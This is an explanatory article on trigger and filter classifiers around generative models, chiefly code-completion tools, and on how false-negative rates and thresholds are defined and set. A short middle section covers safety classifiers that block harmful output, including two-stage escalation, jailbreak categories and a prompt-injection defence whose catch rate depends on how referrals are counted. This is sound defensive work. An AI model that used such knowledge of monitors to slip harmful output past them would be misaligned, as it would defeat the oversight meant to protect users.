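# Trigger and filter classifiers in generative systems: dividing control between them and the cost of false negatives

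## Where a trigger and a filter sit in a generative system

A generative system is software built around a large model that produces text, code or images. Running the large model takes time and money, and people discard much of its output. Operators therefore often add classifiers, much smaller models that sort cases into "let through" and "hold back". A trigger runs before the large model and determines whether the large model runs at all. A filter runs afterwards and determines whether anyone sees the output. Both let through some bad outputs and hold back some that the user would have wanted.

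The best-documented case is code completion, in which a programming editor suggests the next piece of code as the programmer types. JetBrains, which makes the editors IntelliJ IDEA and PyCharm, has built both a trigger and a filter for it. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two work together.

### One request, from keystroke to display

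Say a programmer is writing Kotlin with suggestions from JetBrains' cloud model switched on. A keystroke starts a completion event. The editor has already recorded telemetry, such as how fast the programmer is typing and what they did last, and the trigger uses it to predict whether they would welcome a suggestion. If it predicts that they wouldn't, the event ends without the programmer noticing.

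Otherwise the editor gathers context for the large model, Mellum, which has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training). This context includes the code on both sides of the cursor and related snippets from other files, including files the programmer recently had open. According to *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025), a request typically takes 400 milliseconds, and 700 at the busiest times of the working day. The editor then trims the model's output to stay inside one block of code, such as a loop or a function body.

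The filter then scores the suggestion, and if it passes, it appears as grey text at the cursor. According to JetBrains' *Code completion*, the help page for the 2026.2 version of its assistant, the programmer can press Tab to take the whole suggestion, take it word by word or line by line, press Escape to reject it, or just keep typing or move the cursor. De Moor and colleagues count a press of Tab as an acceptance. They track explicit dismissals (Escape, a mouse click or a cursor movement) separately from continued typing, because a dismissal is more likely to mean that the suggestion annoyed the programmer.

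A trigger is only one way to avoid a generation. GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that runs inside Microsoft's editor VS Code, and VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025) describes three checks the editor makes before it writes a prompt. It checks whether the programmer is typing exactly what the last suggestion proposed, whether a stored suggestion still fits, and whether a request from the previous keystroke is still running. If any of these is true, the editor can avoid a new request without guessing what the programmer wants.

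Newer tools propose edits elsewhere in the code as well as at the cursor, and they respond to more than typing. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight kinds of user action that trigger them, including undoing a change and moving the cursor. Debouncing, which means waiting briefly for a burst of activity to end, reduces the number of requests. Even so, these tools run more often than older ones did, so they have more chances to interrupt the user.

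### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

A trigger or filter of this kind produces a score, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning that the classifier rates acceptance as more likely. The operator picks a threshold, and the classifier lets through cases that score at or above it and blocks the rest. De Moor and colleagues define the positive class as completions that the programmer accepts, and the negative class as completions that the programmer ignores or rejects. Comparing the classifier's decision with what the programmer would have done gives four possible outcomes.

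| | Programmer would accept | Programmer would not accept |
|---|---|---|
| **Score at or above threshold: let through** | True positive: useful output shown | False positive: missed bad output |
| **Score below threshold: blocked** | False negative: lost useful output | True negative: unwanted output avoided |

Suppose five suggestions score 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80, and the programmer would have accepted all but the first and third. A threshold of 0.10 blocks the first but lets the third through, a false positive. A threshold of 0.30 blocks both, but it also blocks the useful suggestion at 0.12, a false negative. No threshold gets all five right, because a useful suggestion scored lower than an unwanted one. Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other, but better features or a better classifier can reduce the overlap in scores.

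For a trigger, the bottom row of the table is partly hypothetical. A trigger blocks a request before the large model generates anything, so a "lost useful output" is a suggestion that the model would have produced and the programmer would have liked. When a filter blocks a suggestion, the suggestion already exists, and an engineer could in principle look at it.

### What each model has to go on

A classifier's inputs are called features. JetBrains' software always collects 120 of them at the start of a completion event, and the trigger can use only these. They include typing speed, previous actions and information about the code around the cursor. The filter can also use a few hundred more, which cover the context the editor gathered, the large model's run and the suggestion itself.

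JetBrains' *AI Code Completion*, a company blog post, gives a more concrete picture of the filter's inputs. Some describe the file and project, such as the programming language and the number and type of imports (the lines that bring in outside code). Others describe behaviour, such as the time since the programmer last typed. The most telling group is probably the one about the suggestion, since the trigger has no counterpart to it:

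- whether every name in the suggested code refers to something that exists
- whether the suggestion repeats itself or resembles the lines around it
- the scores that the large model gave to each token (a word or word fragment) as it wrote
- token entropy, a measure of how widely the model spread its bets over possible next tokens

The filter should therefore be the better of the two classifiers. De Moor and colleagues say so too, though they found exceptions in their own tests.

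Some useful information is unavailable to both the trigger and the filter. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) reports that one predictor of acceptance is how closely the suggestion resembles the code the developer eventually writes, which is unknown when the suggestion is made. The developer's record is available in advance. Accepted suggestions tended to go to developers who had accepted more in the past, and to come after longer gaps between suggestions.

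Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, built a trigger for a VS Code plugin that relies mainly on developer behaviour. Its features include typing speed, pauses, use of undo, the number of open files and the share of suggestions accepted so far in the session. One feature, an estimate of task complexity, comes from parsing the code around the cursor, although the system keeps only the resulting number. Their description of the design as one that never inspects code is therefore not quite right.

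### Boosted trees, and the rules beside them

Both JetBrains models in production are boosted decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the features (is the typing speed above this value? is the language PHP?) and ends in a number. Boosting builds many small trees, fits each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their numbers to get the score. JetBrains uses CatBoost, an open-source boosting library that works well with categorical features, such as the programming language, and does not need much training data.

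Speed matters more here than in most uses of machine learning, because the classifier runs repeatedly as someone types. The trained filter is a 2.5 MB file that runs on the programmer's machine and makes a prediction in 1 to 2 milliseconds, compared with the 400 milliseconds that Mellum typically needs. JetBrains trained it on anonymised usage logs, with extra weight on explicit acceptances and cancellations. The more the programmer then edited or deleted the accepted text, the less the acceptance counted.

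The obvious alternative is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. It can read the code itself, but it is slower. In *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024) of Delft University of Technology measured median delays of 21 to 25 milliseconds for three small transformer classifiers on a server with an older graphics card, against 0.2 milliseconds for a simple statistical model. They had hoped to stay under 10 milliseconds, because the serving software they planned to use already waits about that long to group requests. The 2026 JetBrains team also tried transformers, but could not guarantee their speed on customers' varied hardware. The software that serves the large model would also have needed substantial changes, and a transformer trained on users' code might memorise something sensitive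 and later reveal it.

Fixed rules run beside the learned filter. *Full Line Code Completion* (Semenkin, Bibaev and colleagues, 2024) describes these rules for JetBrains' smaller completion model, which runs entirely on the user's machine. One set removes dangerous commands (such as deleting a database), secrets such as access keys, and profanity. Another drops any suggestion that the generating model itself scored low. The third removes incorrect code: undefined names, mismatched types, and the wrong number of arguments. This check is the slowest because the editor has to analyse the program, so it runs last, under a time limit. If the check doesn't finish in time, the editor does not show the suggestion. Semenkin and colleagues found that this rule removed 1% of valuable suggestions (lost useful outputs, in the table's terms), which they considered acceptable for showing only valid code.

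De Moor and colleagues kept some of these rules, including the one that removes code that does not compile, when they tested the filter for the cloud model. The learned filter also uses the results of the same code analysis as features. Because the rules and the learned filter overlap, it is hard to say how much of the filtering is due to the learned part.

A low-score rule can also serve as the whole filter, with no second model. Google's Smart Paste, which adjusts code after a programmer pastes it, started with such a filter. *Smart Paste* (2025) reports that the developers used the model's own probability for each proposed edit as the score and rejected edits below a threshold. They later added a fixed rule against suggestions that deleted the entire pasted snippet, because early testers found these frustrating.

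Users also have some control over the filtering. The JetBrains help page, dated September 2026, lists three settings. "Focused", the default, applies strict filters, "Balanced" applies softer ones, and "Creative" turns all of them off.

### Why bother: the 31% funnel

Both models are useful because most generations go unused. At JetBrains, 31% of generations reach the screen and programmers accept 31% of those, so only about one in ten ends up in someone's code. Some are wasted because the programmer keeps typing during those 400 milliseconds, and the suggestion may no longer match the text before the cursor when it arrives.

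The evaluation data show the same pattern. Across the four languages the team studied, the trigger's data have between 8.7 and 11.5 negatives for every positive, while the filter's have between 2.2 and 2.5. Positives therefore make up about one in ten of the trigger's cases and nearly one in three of the filter's.

De Moor and colleagues conclude from the funnel that JetBrains could in theory skip two-thirds of its generations without any user noticing, and close to 90% without losing an acceptance. No real trigger will come near these upper limits. To reach the second, a trigger would have to predict perfectly, before the large model had generated anything, which suggestions people would accept.

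### Copilot's contextual filter

The idea predates JetBrains' version. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how reverse engineering in 2022 revealed a "contextual filter score" inside GitHub Copilot. Despite the name, it was a trigger, since it ran before the large model. It used logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant to get a total *z*, and converts *z* into a score with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It had 11 features and skipped any request that scored below 15%, which corresponds to a *z* of about −1.73.

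The Delft paper lists the weights for the version of June 2022. Blank space after the cursor added 0.700 to the total, which doubles the odds. The last character before the cursor changed the total by between −1.56 and +1.15, and digits lowered it, presumably because the rest of a number is hard to guess. Markdown, a format for ordinary prose, had the lowest weight of any language. Before using the score, Copilot applied two fixed rules. It made no request if the prompt had fewer than 10 characters, or if the cursor was in the middle of a line with anything but closing punctuation after it. GitHub never said what the score was meant to predict, but Jackson and colleagues guess that it was the chance of acceptance.

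This describes an earlier version of Copilot. VS Code's November 2025 account of Copilot's pipeline lists seven steps and mentions no such score, although the omission does not prove that GitHub removed it. Some newer tools use the generating model itself to decide whether to suggest anything. The editing models that Lyu and colleagues examined can return an empty answer when no edit seems worthwhile. Cursor, the editor that Jackson and colleagues work on, trains its model on which suggestions users accept and reject, so that it produces fewer unwanted ones. This reduces interruptions but saves less computing than a trigger does, because the large model still has to run on every keystroke and cursor movement, which at Cursor amounts to more than 400 million requests a day.

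### Blocking harmful output

The second use of paired classifiers is to stop a model from giving people dangerous material, such as help with building a weapon. The layout is similar. A first stage that uses little compute checks all the traffic, and a second stage that uses more compute looks closely at the small part that seems suspicious. Passing a case to the second stage is called escalation. A false alarm in the first stage need not block anyone, because the second stage can still clear the case. The positive class is now harmful output, so a false negative is a harmful answer that reached the user, whereas in code completion a false negative is a useful suggestion that the user never saw.

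## What counts as a false negative

"False negative" means opposite things in code completion and harm blocking, because a positive verdict lets the output through in the first and stops or escalates it in the second.

| | Code completion | Blocking harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive case** | A suggestion the programmer would accept | A harmful prompt or exchange |
| **Negative case** | A suggestion the programmer would ignore or reject | A harmless prompt or exchange |
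| **False negative** | Lost useful output: the system blocks a welcome suggestion | Missed bad output: the system lets harm through |
| **False positive** | Missed bad output: an unwanted suggestion appears | Lost useful output: the system blocks a harmless answer |
| **False-negative rate (FNR)** | Useful suggestions blocked ÷ all useful suggestions | Harmful cases let through ÷ all harmful cases |

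A false negative rate (FNR) means little until its author names the positive class, because a code-completion team has to block less to lower its FNR, while a safety team has to block more. "Lost useful output" and "missed bad output" are safer terms because they mean the same thing for both teams.

Safety researchers also differ in what they label. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), from Anthropic, labels whole exchanges, meaning a prompt together with the answer, and treats an exchange as positive if it contains harmful content that the model should refuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) labels only the prompt, because Google DeepMind's classifiers look for requests for help with cyberattacks. If a prompt classifier misses such a request but the model declines to help anyway, the classifier has still made a false negative,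 although no bad output reached anyone.

Some detectors can also refer a case for review instead of allowing or blocking it, and the FNR can depend heavily on how referrals are counted. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tests a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. In a single run, the defence caught either 94.77% or 0.80% of malicious records, depending on how the three verdicts are reduced to two, so its FNR was either 5.2% or 99.2%. The lower FNR presumably counts referrals as catches, and the higher one counts only outright denials.

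In a two-stage system, the first stage's false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful cases that it fails to escalate to the second. The whole system's FNR also includes the harmful cases that the second stage wrongly clears.

### The share lost and the share of blocked items

Suppose a code-completion tool generates 1,000 suggestions, of which 200 are useful. A filter blocks 300, and 15 of those were useful. Two percentages describe this loss:

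- 15 of the 300 blocked suggestions were useful, which is 5%.
- 15 of the 200 useful suggestions never appeared, which is 7.5%.

Only the 7.5% is the FNR. Statisticians call the 5% the false omission rate. It tells an engineer how often a decision to block was wrong, whereas the FNR tells them how much of the tool's value the filter removed. A simple formula connects the two:

FNR = share of all suggestions blocked × useful share of blocked suggestions ÷ useful share of all suggestions

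In this example, the FNR is 0.30 × 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 0.075, or 7.5%. If the filter blocked 600 suggestions and 5% of those were still useful, the FNR would double to 15%. It would also rise if useful suggestions were rarer. If only 50 of the 1,000 suggestions were useful, blocking 15 of them would give an FNR of 30%.

Published figures often give the share of blocked items that were useful, or its complement, and readers can easily mistake either for an FNR. *Don't Complete It!* (2022) describes a trigger for code completion. According to de Moor and colleagues at JetBrains, it can reject 20% of requests, 97.4% of which would have led to unhelpful completions. The other 2.6% of blocked requests were useful, which is 0.52% of all requests. If 30% of all requests would have produced something useful, the trigger's FNR is 1.7%. If only 10% would have, it is 5.2%.

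Even careful authors mix up the names of these rates. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) sets a minimum for the share of hidden suggestions that programmers would have rejected, and wrongly calls that share the "true negative rate" in one place and "FNR" in another.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, can't replace an FNR either. The invented filter shows 185 useful suggestions and blocks 285 unwanted ones, so its accuracy is 47%. A filter that blocked everything would have an accuracy of 80% on the same suggestions, but an FNR of 100%. Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. The acceptance predictor in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* has an accuracy of 97.3% on an imbalanced dataset and 92.2% on a balanced one.

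In harm blocking, the corresponding mistake is to confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flagged messages that are harmless. A classifier might catch 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. If 1% of 10,000 messages are harmful, it flags 90 harmful and 99 harmless messages, so more than half of its flags are wrong. If 10% are harmful, it flags 900 harmful and 90 harmless messages, so only one flag in eleven is wrong. To account for this, *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, reports precision (the share of flagged messages that are harmful) assuming that 1%, 5% and 10% of all messages are harmful.

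### When is a suggestion useful?

All these calculations assume that someone knows which suggestions were useful. In practice, engineers usually treat accepted suggestions as useful, because the editor records acceptance automatically. *Don't Complete It!* instead defines an unhelpful completion as one that fails to make the developer more productive, which can include an accepted suggestion that takes a long time to debug. This definition is closer to what people want from the tool, but keystroke logs don't measure productivity directly.

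A rejected suggestion can still help. De Moor and colleagues at Delft give the example of a suggestion that reminds the programmer of a function's name but gets the arguments wrong. The programmer may then type the correct call by hand, and the suggestion is logged as rejected. If a filter learns to block such suggestions, the programmer loses this help, but the filter's measured false negative rate doesn't rise.

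The opposite problem occurs when a programmer accepts a suggestion and then removes it. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) tracked accepted Copilot suggestions for 2,047 users. For the average user, 64% were unchanged after 30 seconds and 46% after ten minutes. After ten minutes, 76% were either unchanged or had only small edits.

In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) recorded both kinds of case among 55 programming students. They counted a suggestion as accepted if the student typed it out by hand, and as rejected if the student pressed Tab but immediately edited or deleted the text. The table compares their labels with the simpler rule that every press of Tab is an acceptance.

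| What the student did | Average per student | Tab rule | Hutchison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed Tab and left the text alone | 17.1 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Typed the suggestion by hand | 1.3 | Rejected | Accepted |
| Pressed Tab, then edited at once | 17.7 | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pressed Tab, then deleted at once | 0.6 | Accepted | Rejected |
| Ignored the suggestion | 36.3 | Rejected | Rejected |
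| **Total accepted** | | **35.4** | **18.4** |

Depending on the rule, about 48% or 25% of suggestions count as positives. The exact numbers may not apply to professionals, because the participants were students on an introductory course, they varied widely, and the tool deliberately showed them some wrong suggestions. Students who pressed Tab more often also tended to accept more of the wrong suggestions (rank correlation 0.73), so acceptance is weak evidence that a suggestion was correct.

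A stricter label isn't necessarily better, because a suggestion that the user edits may still have been a good starting point. Ziegler and colleagues compared their usage data with a survey and found that acceptance rate was the best single predictor of how productive users felt, with a correlation of 0.24. The share of accepted suggestions that stayed unchanged for ten minutes had a correlation of about zero. However, 0.24 is a modest correlation, and the survey measured how productive users felt rather than how productive they were.

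Some measures fall between counting every acceptance and counting only untouched text. Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, propose a "strong acceptance rate" for a tool that writes IT automation scripts. A suggestion counts if the user changes less than half of it and leaves the critical parts alone, and 49.08% of suggestions met this standard. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company now also tracks how many accepted characters remain in the code, because a heavy focus on acceptance rate could favour short, simple suggestions. For a filter, a graded label seems better than a yes-or-no one, because losing a suggestion that the programmer would have kept whole is worse than losing one that they would have mostly rewritten.

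Programmers sometimes use a shortcut to request a suggestion and then reject it. Whether this counts as a positive depends on what the classifier has to decide. A trigger predicts whether someone wants a suggestion at this moment, and the request shows that they did, even if the suggestion was poor. A filter judges the particular suggestion, so the rejection matters more. The Delft team was building a trigger and counted all manual requests as positive, which also made the trigger less dependent on the model's quality.

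The last hard case is a suggestion that goes stale because the programmer types something else before it arrives. It is reasonable to count this as a negative for a trigger, since the generation was wasted, but it is better to leave it out for a filter, because the programmer never judged the suggestion.

JetBrains' data seem to follow this pattern. The company's 31% funnel implies about 9.4 negatives per positive among all generations, and 2.2 among those shown. The first ratio fits the trigger's data and the second fits the filter's, so the stale cases are probably counted as negatives in the trigger's data and left out of the filter's.

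Stale cases also affect the two percentages differently. Suppose the tool in the invented example produced another 1,000 suggestions that went stale, and the classifier blocked 500 of them. The share of blocked suggestions that are useful would fall from 5% to 1.9%, because the 15 useful ones would be among 800. The FNR would still be 7.5%, since it depends only on the positives.

### One classifier, several false-negative rates

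The offline test by De Moor and colleagues at Delft shows how much the choice of positive class can matter. They used logs from Code4Me, a research plugin that completes one line at a time. In their test set, they counted 6,118 manual requests and 431 automatic suggestions that programmers accepted as positives, and 15,889 automatic suggestions that programmers rejected or ignored as negatives.

Their best classifier by average score was JonBERTa-head, a small transformer that reads the code around the cursor and takes in telemetry just before its final decision. It let through 98.6% of the manual requests and 78.0% of the accepted automatic suggestions. The losses are therefore:

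- Manual requests: 1.4% of 6,118, or about 86
- Accepted automatic suggestions: 22.0% of 431, or about 95
- All positives: (86 + 95) ÷ (6,118 + 431) = 181 ÷ 6,549, or about 2.8%

Manual requests make up 93% of the positives, so the pooled FNR is below 3% even though the classifier blocked more than a fifth of the automatic suggestions that people had accepted. The Delft team avoided this problem in its own summary score by giving equal weight to manual requests, accepted automatic suggestions and rejected ones.

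The same calculation for the other classifiers in the test shows that the pooled rate is not very informative. Logistic regression is the simple method early Copilot used. CodeBERTa reads only code, and JonBERTa-attn mixes in telemetry earlier than JonBERTa-head does.

| Classifier | Manual requests lost | Accepted automatic suggestions lost | Pooled FNR | Rejected automatic suggestions blocked |
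|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, telemetry only | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Logistic regression, all features | 1.5% | 33.9% | 3.6% | 65.0% |
| CodeBERTa | 1.5% | 25.3% | 3.1% | 73.1% |
| JonBERTa-attn | 1.4% | 25.0% | 3.0% | 72.5% |
| JonBERTa-head | 1.4% | 22.0% | 2.8% | 71.4% |

The classifier with the lowest FNR is useless because it lets nearly everything through. Among the other four, the loss of accepted automatic suggestions varies by almost 12 percentage points, but the pooled FNR varies by less than one point. JonBERTa-head's 22.0% loss is uncertain because it rests on only 431 cases. Given the paper's margin of 6.2 points, the classifier may have lost from 68 to 122 of them, but the pooled FNR would only move from 2.4% to 3.2% across that range.

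Manual requests were probably also easier to classify. Code4Me made automatic suggestions only after certain characters, such as a full stop or an opening bracket, while programmers could request one anywhere. A classifier could therefore recognise many manual requests from the character before the cursor, without learning much about what programmers want. Logistic regression with a few such text features let through 98.6% of manual requests.

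Kramár and colleagues avoid this kind of pooling in harm blocking by measuring the FNR separately for short attacks, long prompts, multi-turn conversations, known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and attacks from automated testing. A good result on a common, easy kind of attack then can't hide a poor one elsewhere.

Suppose the Delft team had counted only accepted suggestions as positive, as JetBrains later did. Manual requests that ended in rejection made up 47% of the positives, or about 3,078 cases. Removing them leaves roughly 3,040 accepted manual suggestions and the 431 automatic ones. If JonBERTa-head missed 1.4% of the manual ones, as it did overall, its FNR would be about 4%. If the tool always answers manual requests, only the automatic suggestions depend on the trigger, and the relevant FNR is 22%.

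That last figure is the most useful for a trigger that controls only automatic suggestions. The manual requests are still some evidence of where people wanted help that the plugin hadn't offered. The Delft team included them partly for this reason, since it wanted a trigger that could work at any cursor position.

The 22% loss also looks small as a share of blocked items. Among automatic suggestions, JonBERTa-head blocked about 11,345 that programmers had rejected and 95 that they had accepted. Accepted suggestions made up only 0.8% of those blocked, because rejected suggestions outnumbered accepted ones by 37 to 1 overall.

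De Moor and colleagues at JetBrains cite the Delft work as having a 34% filter rate with a 3% false-negative rate. The 3% matches the pooled offline result, but the 34% matches the share of requests that JonBERTa-head blocked in a later live trial. In the offline test it blocked about 51% of cases, so the two numbers describe different sets of requests. The share of welcome automatic suggestions that programmers would lose is also about seven times the 3% figure.

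## What a false negative costs and where to set the threshold

Moving a filter's threshold to reduce false negatives increases false positives, so the right threshold depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. An operator therefore cannot judge from the false-negative rate alone whether it is too high.

### From two costs to one threshold

Suppose that losing a useful suggestion costs the programmer *L* and that seeing an unwanted one costs *U*. The unit could be seconds, money or annoyance, because only the ratio matters. If a suggestion has a chance *p* of being useful, hiding it costs *p* × *L* on average and showing it costs (1 − *p*) × *U*. Showing it is better when

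*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *U*, or equivalently *p* > *U* ÷ (*U* + *L*).

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the threshold, *t*. Turning it around gives the cost ratio that a threshold implies:

*L* ÷ *U* = (1 − *t*) ÷ *t*

Anyone who picks a threshold therefore also picks a cost ratio, whether they meant to or not.

| Threshold | Unwanted suggestions that are as bad as one lost useful suggestion |
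|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 15% | 5.7 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 1 |

In an example from Jackson and colleagues at Cursor, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, so showing it is better than showing nothing only if *p* is above 25%. These rewards make losing one useful suggestion as bad as showing three unwanted ones. Early Copilot's 15% threshold implies that losing one useful suggestion is as bad as showing about 5.7 unwanted ones, if its score really was the chance of acceptance.

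The rule requires true probabilities, but a classifier only supplies estimates. Its scores are calibrated if programmers accept about 15% of suggestions that score 15%, about 40% of those that score 40%, and so on. Mozannar and colleagues describe their model of Copilot acceptances as well calibrated, with an average gap of 10 percentage points between predicted and actual acceptance. If the gap were that large at a score of 15%, the true chance of acceptance could be 5% or 25%, which would imply a cost ratio of 19 or 3. An operator should check how often people accept suggestions that score close to a threshold before inferring a cost ratio from it.

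The ratio applies only at the threshold. In the last section's invented example, 5% of the blocked suggestions were useful, but the filter's threshold could easily have been 15%, because many blocked suggestions score far below the threshold and pull the average down.

People also disagree about the costs. Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2*, a company post about the completion tool in the Windsurf editor, describes interviews in which some users called a model "too aggressive" and others found the same model too timid. Cognition responded by letting users choose the level, much as JetBrains does with its three filter settings. A programmer who can dismiss a bad suggestion at a glance has a low *U* and should prefer a lower threshold than one who loses their train of thought when a bad suggestion appears.

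### Counting the cost in time

Mozannar and colleagues derive a threshold from the time that a suggestion costs or saves. It has four terms, all of them averages:

- **Verification:** the time it takes to read the suggestion and decide whether to accept it.
- **Latency:** the time the programmer spends waiting for the suggestion.
- **Writing:** the time it takes to write the code by hand after rejecting the suggestion.
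- **Editing:** the time it takes to fix the suggestion after accepting it.

The tool should hide a suggestion if its chance of acceptance is below

*P\** = (verification + latency) ÷ (writing − editing)

The numerator is the time every suggestion takes, and the denominator is the time an accepted one saves. If verification takes 2 seconds, latency 0.5, writing 14 and editing 4, then *P\** is 2.5 ÷ 10, or 25%. Showing a suggestion that the programmer rejects wastes 2.5 seconds, while hiding one they would have accepted loses 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 seconds. The second loss is three times the first, as in Cursor's example, because this is the same rule with losses measured in seconds.

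Each suggestion has its own *P\**. Latency counts only if the programmer is waiting, so for someone who keeps typing, the threshold in this example falls to 20%. The threshold can also exceed 100%. For example, a closing bracket that takes 0.3 seconds to type and a second to check isn't worth suggesting even if it is certain to be right. The Microsoft team's model gave completions of half-typed words some of the lowest probabilities of acceptance. The team suspects that these suggestions interrupted people already typing the word, and that the interruption outweighed the few keystrokes saved.

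The formula rests on three assumptions:

1. The programmer either accepts or rejects the suggestion. In the team's data, people browsed through alternatives less than 1% of the time.
2. Editing an accepted suggestion takes less time than writing the code after a rejection.
3. A rejected suggestion has no effect on how long the programmer then takes to write the code.

The third assumption is the most doubtful, since a rejected suggestion can remind a programmer of a function's name. If the reminder saves one second of writing, the threshold in the example falls from 25% to about 17%. If the suggestion instead misleads the programmer and adds a second, the threshold rises to about 32%.

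Mozannar and colleagues could not put the formula into practice because they could estimate only one part of it well, the chance of acceptance. They measured verification time as the gap between a suggestion's appearance and the programmer's response. Their best model for predicting this time explained 13% of the variation (R² = 0.13), little better than guessing the median every time. They could not tell from the logs whether the programmer spent the gap reading the suggestion, thinking about something else or looking at documentation. They expected editing and writing times to be even harder to predict.

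What the programmer is doing also affects the chance of acceptance. In an earlier study, 21 programmers reviewed their own sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each point. Adding these labels to an acceptance model raised its accuracy from 61.9% to 83.6%. An ordinary filter has no such labels, so it gives a suggestion the same score whether the programmer is stuck or busy typing.

A fixed threshold can still be safe if it is lower than *P\** for every suggestion, because the filter then hides only suggestions that would have wasted time. But to find such a threshold, the team needs some idea of the lowest *P\**, and therefore of the times it couldn't predict.

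Times are easier to measure in a narrower task, such as inline autocomplete. For *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024) had nine people type 42 everyday sentences with and without suggestions, and compared how long they took to press the same key at the same point. A correct suggestion delayed the next keystroke by about 9 milliseconds and a wrong one by about 50, and longer suggestions did not cause longer delays. In a simulation that used these delays, the best threshold was zero, which means always showing a suggestion.

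That result depends partly on the assumption that each character takes 521 milliseconds to write, a figure from a system that reads handwriting from muscle signals. Typing is faster, but even at 200 milliseconds per character, a correct five-letter suggestion would save nearly a second, and the threshold would be only about 5%. Chitnis and colleagues don't recommend constant suggestions, because users dislike them, so delay is evidently only one of the drawbacks of an unwanted suggestion. Code also takes longer to check than the next word of a text message, so the delays are probably longer in code completion.

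### Why acceptance is a poor measure of value

Since the times are hard to estimate, code-completion filters usually apply one threshold to the chance that the user will accept a suggestion. The main objection is that this treats all accepted suggestions as equally valuable. The table compares two invented suggestions, ignoring latency.

| | Short suggestion | Long suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance | 40% | 20% |
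| Verification time | 1 second | 4 seconds |
| Writing time minus editing time | 2 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Average time saved by showing it | −0.2 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Decision with a fixed 25% threshold | Show | Hide |
| Time-based threshold *P\** | 50% | 10% |
| Decision with the time-based threshold | Hide | Show |

The fixed threshold gets both decisions wrong. It shows a suggestion that wastes a little time and hides one that would save a lot.

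Mozannar and colleagues tested for this bias using 164 Python problems with known solutions. They cut each solution off after every token and ranked the resulting candidates, from a single token to the complete answer, with a model trained to predict acceptance. Every candidate was correct as far as it went, so ideally the complete answer would rank first. When the model was given only the problem description, the top-ranked candidates were spread almost evenly across all lengths. When it was also given the first one to three lines of the solution, the top-ranked candidate ended within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems and was just the first token for at least 40.

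This is probably because a first line is more likely to be right than a whole function. A tool can therefore raise its acceptance rate by offering a function one line at a time, although the programmer must then press Tab more often for the same code. The experiment is limited because no programmer judged the candidates and the model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short.

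GitHub also worried about this bias, so it optimised Copilot for accepted and retained characters as well as for acceptance rate. It reported that a new model raised accepted and retained characters by 20% and acceptance rate by 12%. Optimising for more than acceptance has its own risks. An early version of the model learned to write completions that were too long and padded with comments, so GitHub added penalties for unnecessary comments.

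Counting only acceptances can also hide a drop in how much text users keep. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a live comparison between a new model and the two models it was meant to replace. With the new model, the number of accepted suggestions per user didn't change significantly, but users kept 13% fewer characters 30 seconds after accepting them. After an earlier drop in retained characters, the team had suspected that people were accepting a promising start and then rewriting or deleting it because the rest was missing. Retained characters can mislead too, because longer suggestions raise the count even if users keep the same share of each one.

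Another weakness of the acceptance *rate* is that a tool can raise it just by showing fewer suggestions. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 suggestions are useful, and the filter shows 700, including 185 useful ones, for an acceptance rate of 26% and an FNR of 7.5%. A much stricter filter might show only 100, including 60 useful ones, which would raise the acceptance rate to 60% but also raise the FNR to 70%. Cognition warns that this approach leads to a tool that appears once an hour to suggest the obvious. When it developed its new model, it kept the frequency of predictions constant and tried to increase the total amount of accepted code.

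Many suggestions are neither clearly useful nor clearly useless. *From Guessing to Placeholding* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tencent, analysed 3 million interactions with a code completion tool. In 61% of cases, the user either accepted the suggestion and then edited it, or rejected it and then wrote code that was more than 80% similar to it. The study proposes a third option besides showing or hiding a suggestion, in which the model writes the parts it is sure of and leaves a blank where it would have to guess. The user can then jump to the blank and fill it in.

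The decision about each blank follows the same logic as the cost-ratio rule. The model should leave one when its confidence in its best guess is below

1 − (cost of filling a blank ÷ cost of correcting a wrong guess)

If filling a blank takes one second and correcting a wrong guess takes four, the model should guess only when it is at least 75% confident. Zhu and colleagues report that blanks cut the expected effort of editing by 19% to 50%. This figure comes from their own model of editing effort, which assumes that blanks take less effort to fill than errors take to correct. The right threshold varies with the code, so they train the model to learn where to leave blanks instead of applying the formula directly.

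### Training the generator to stay silent

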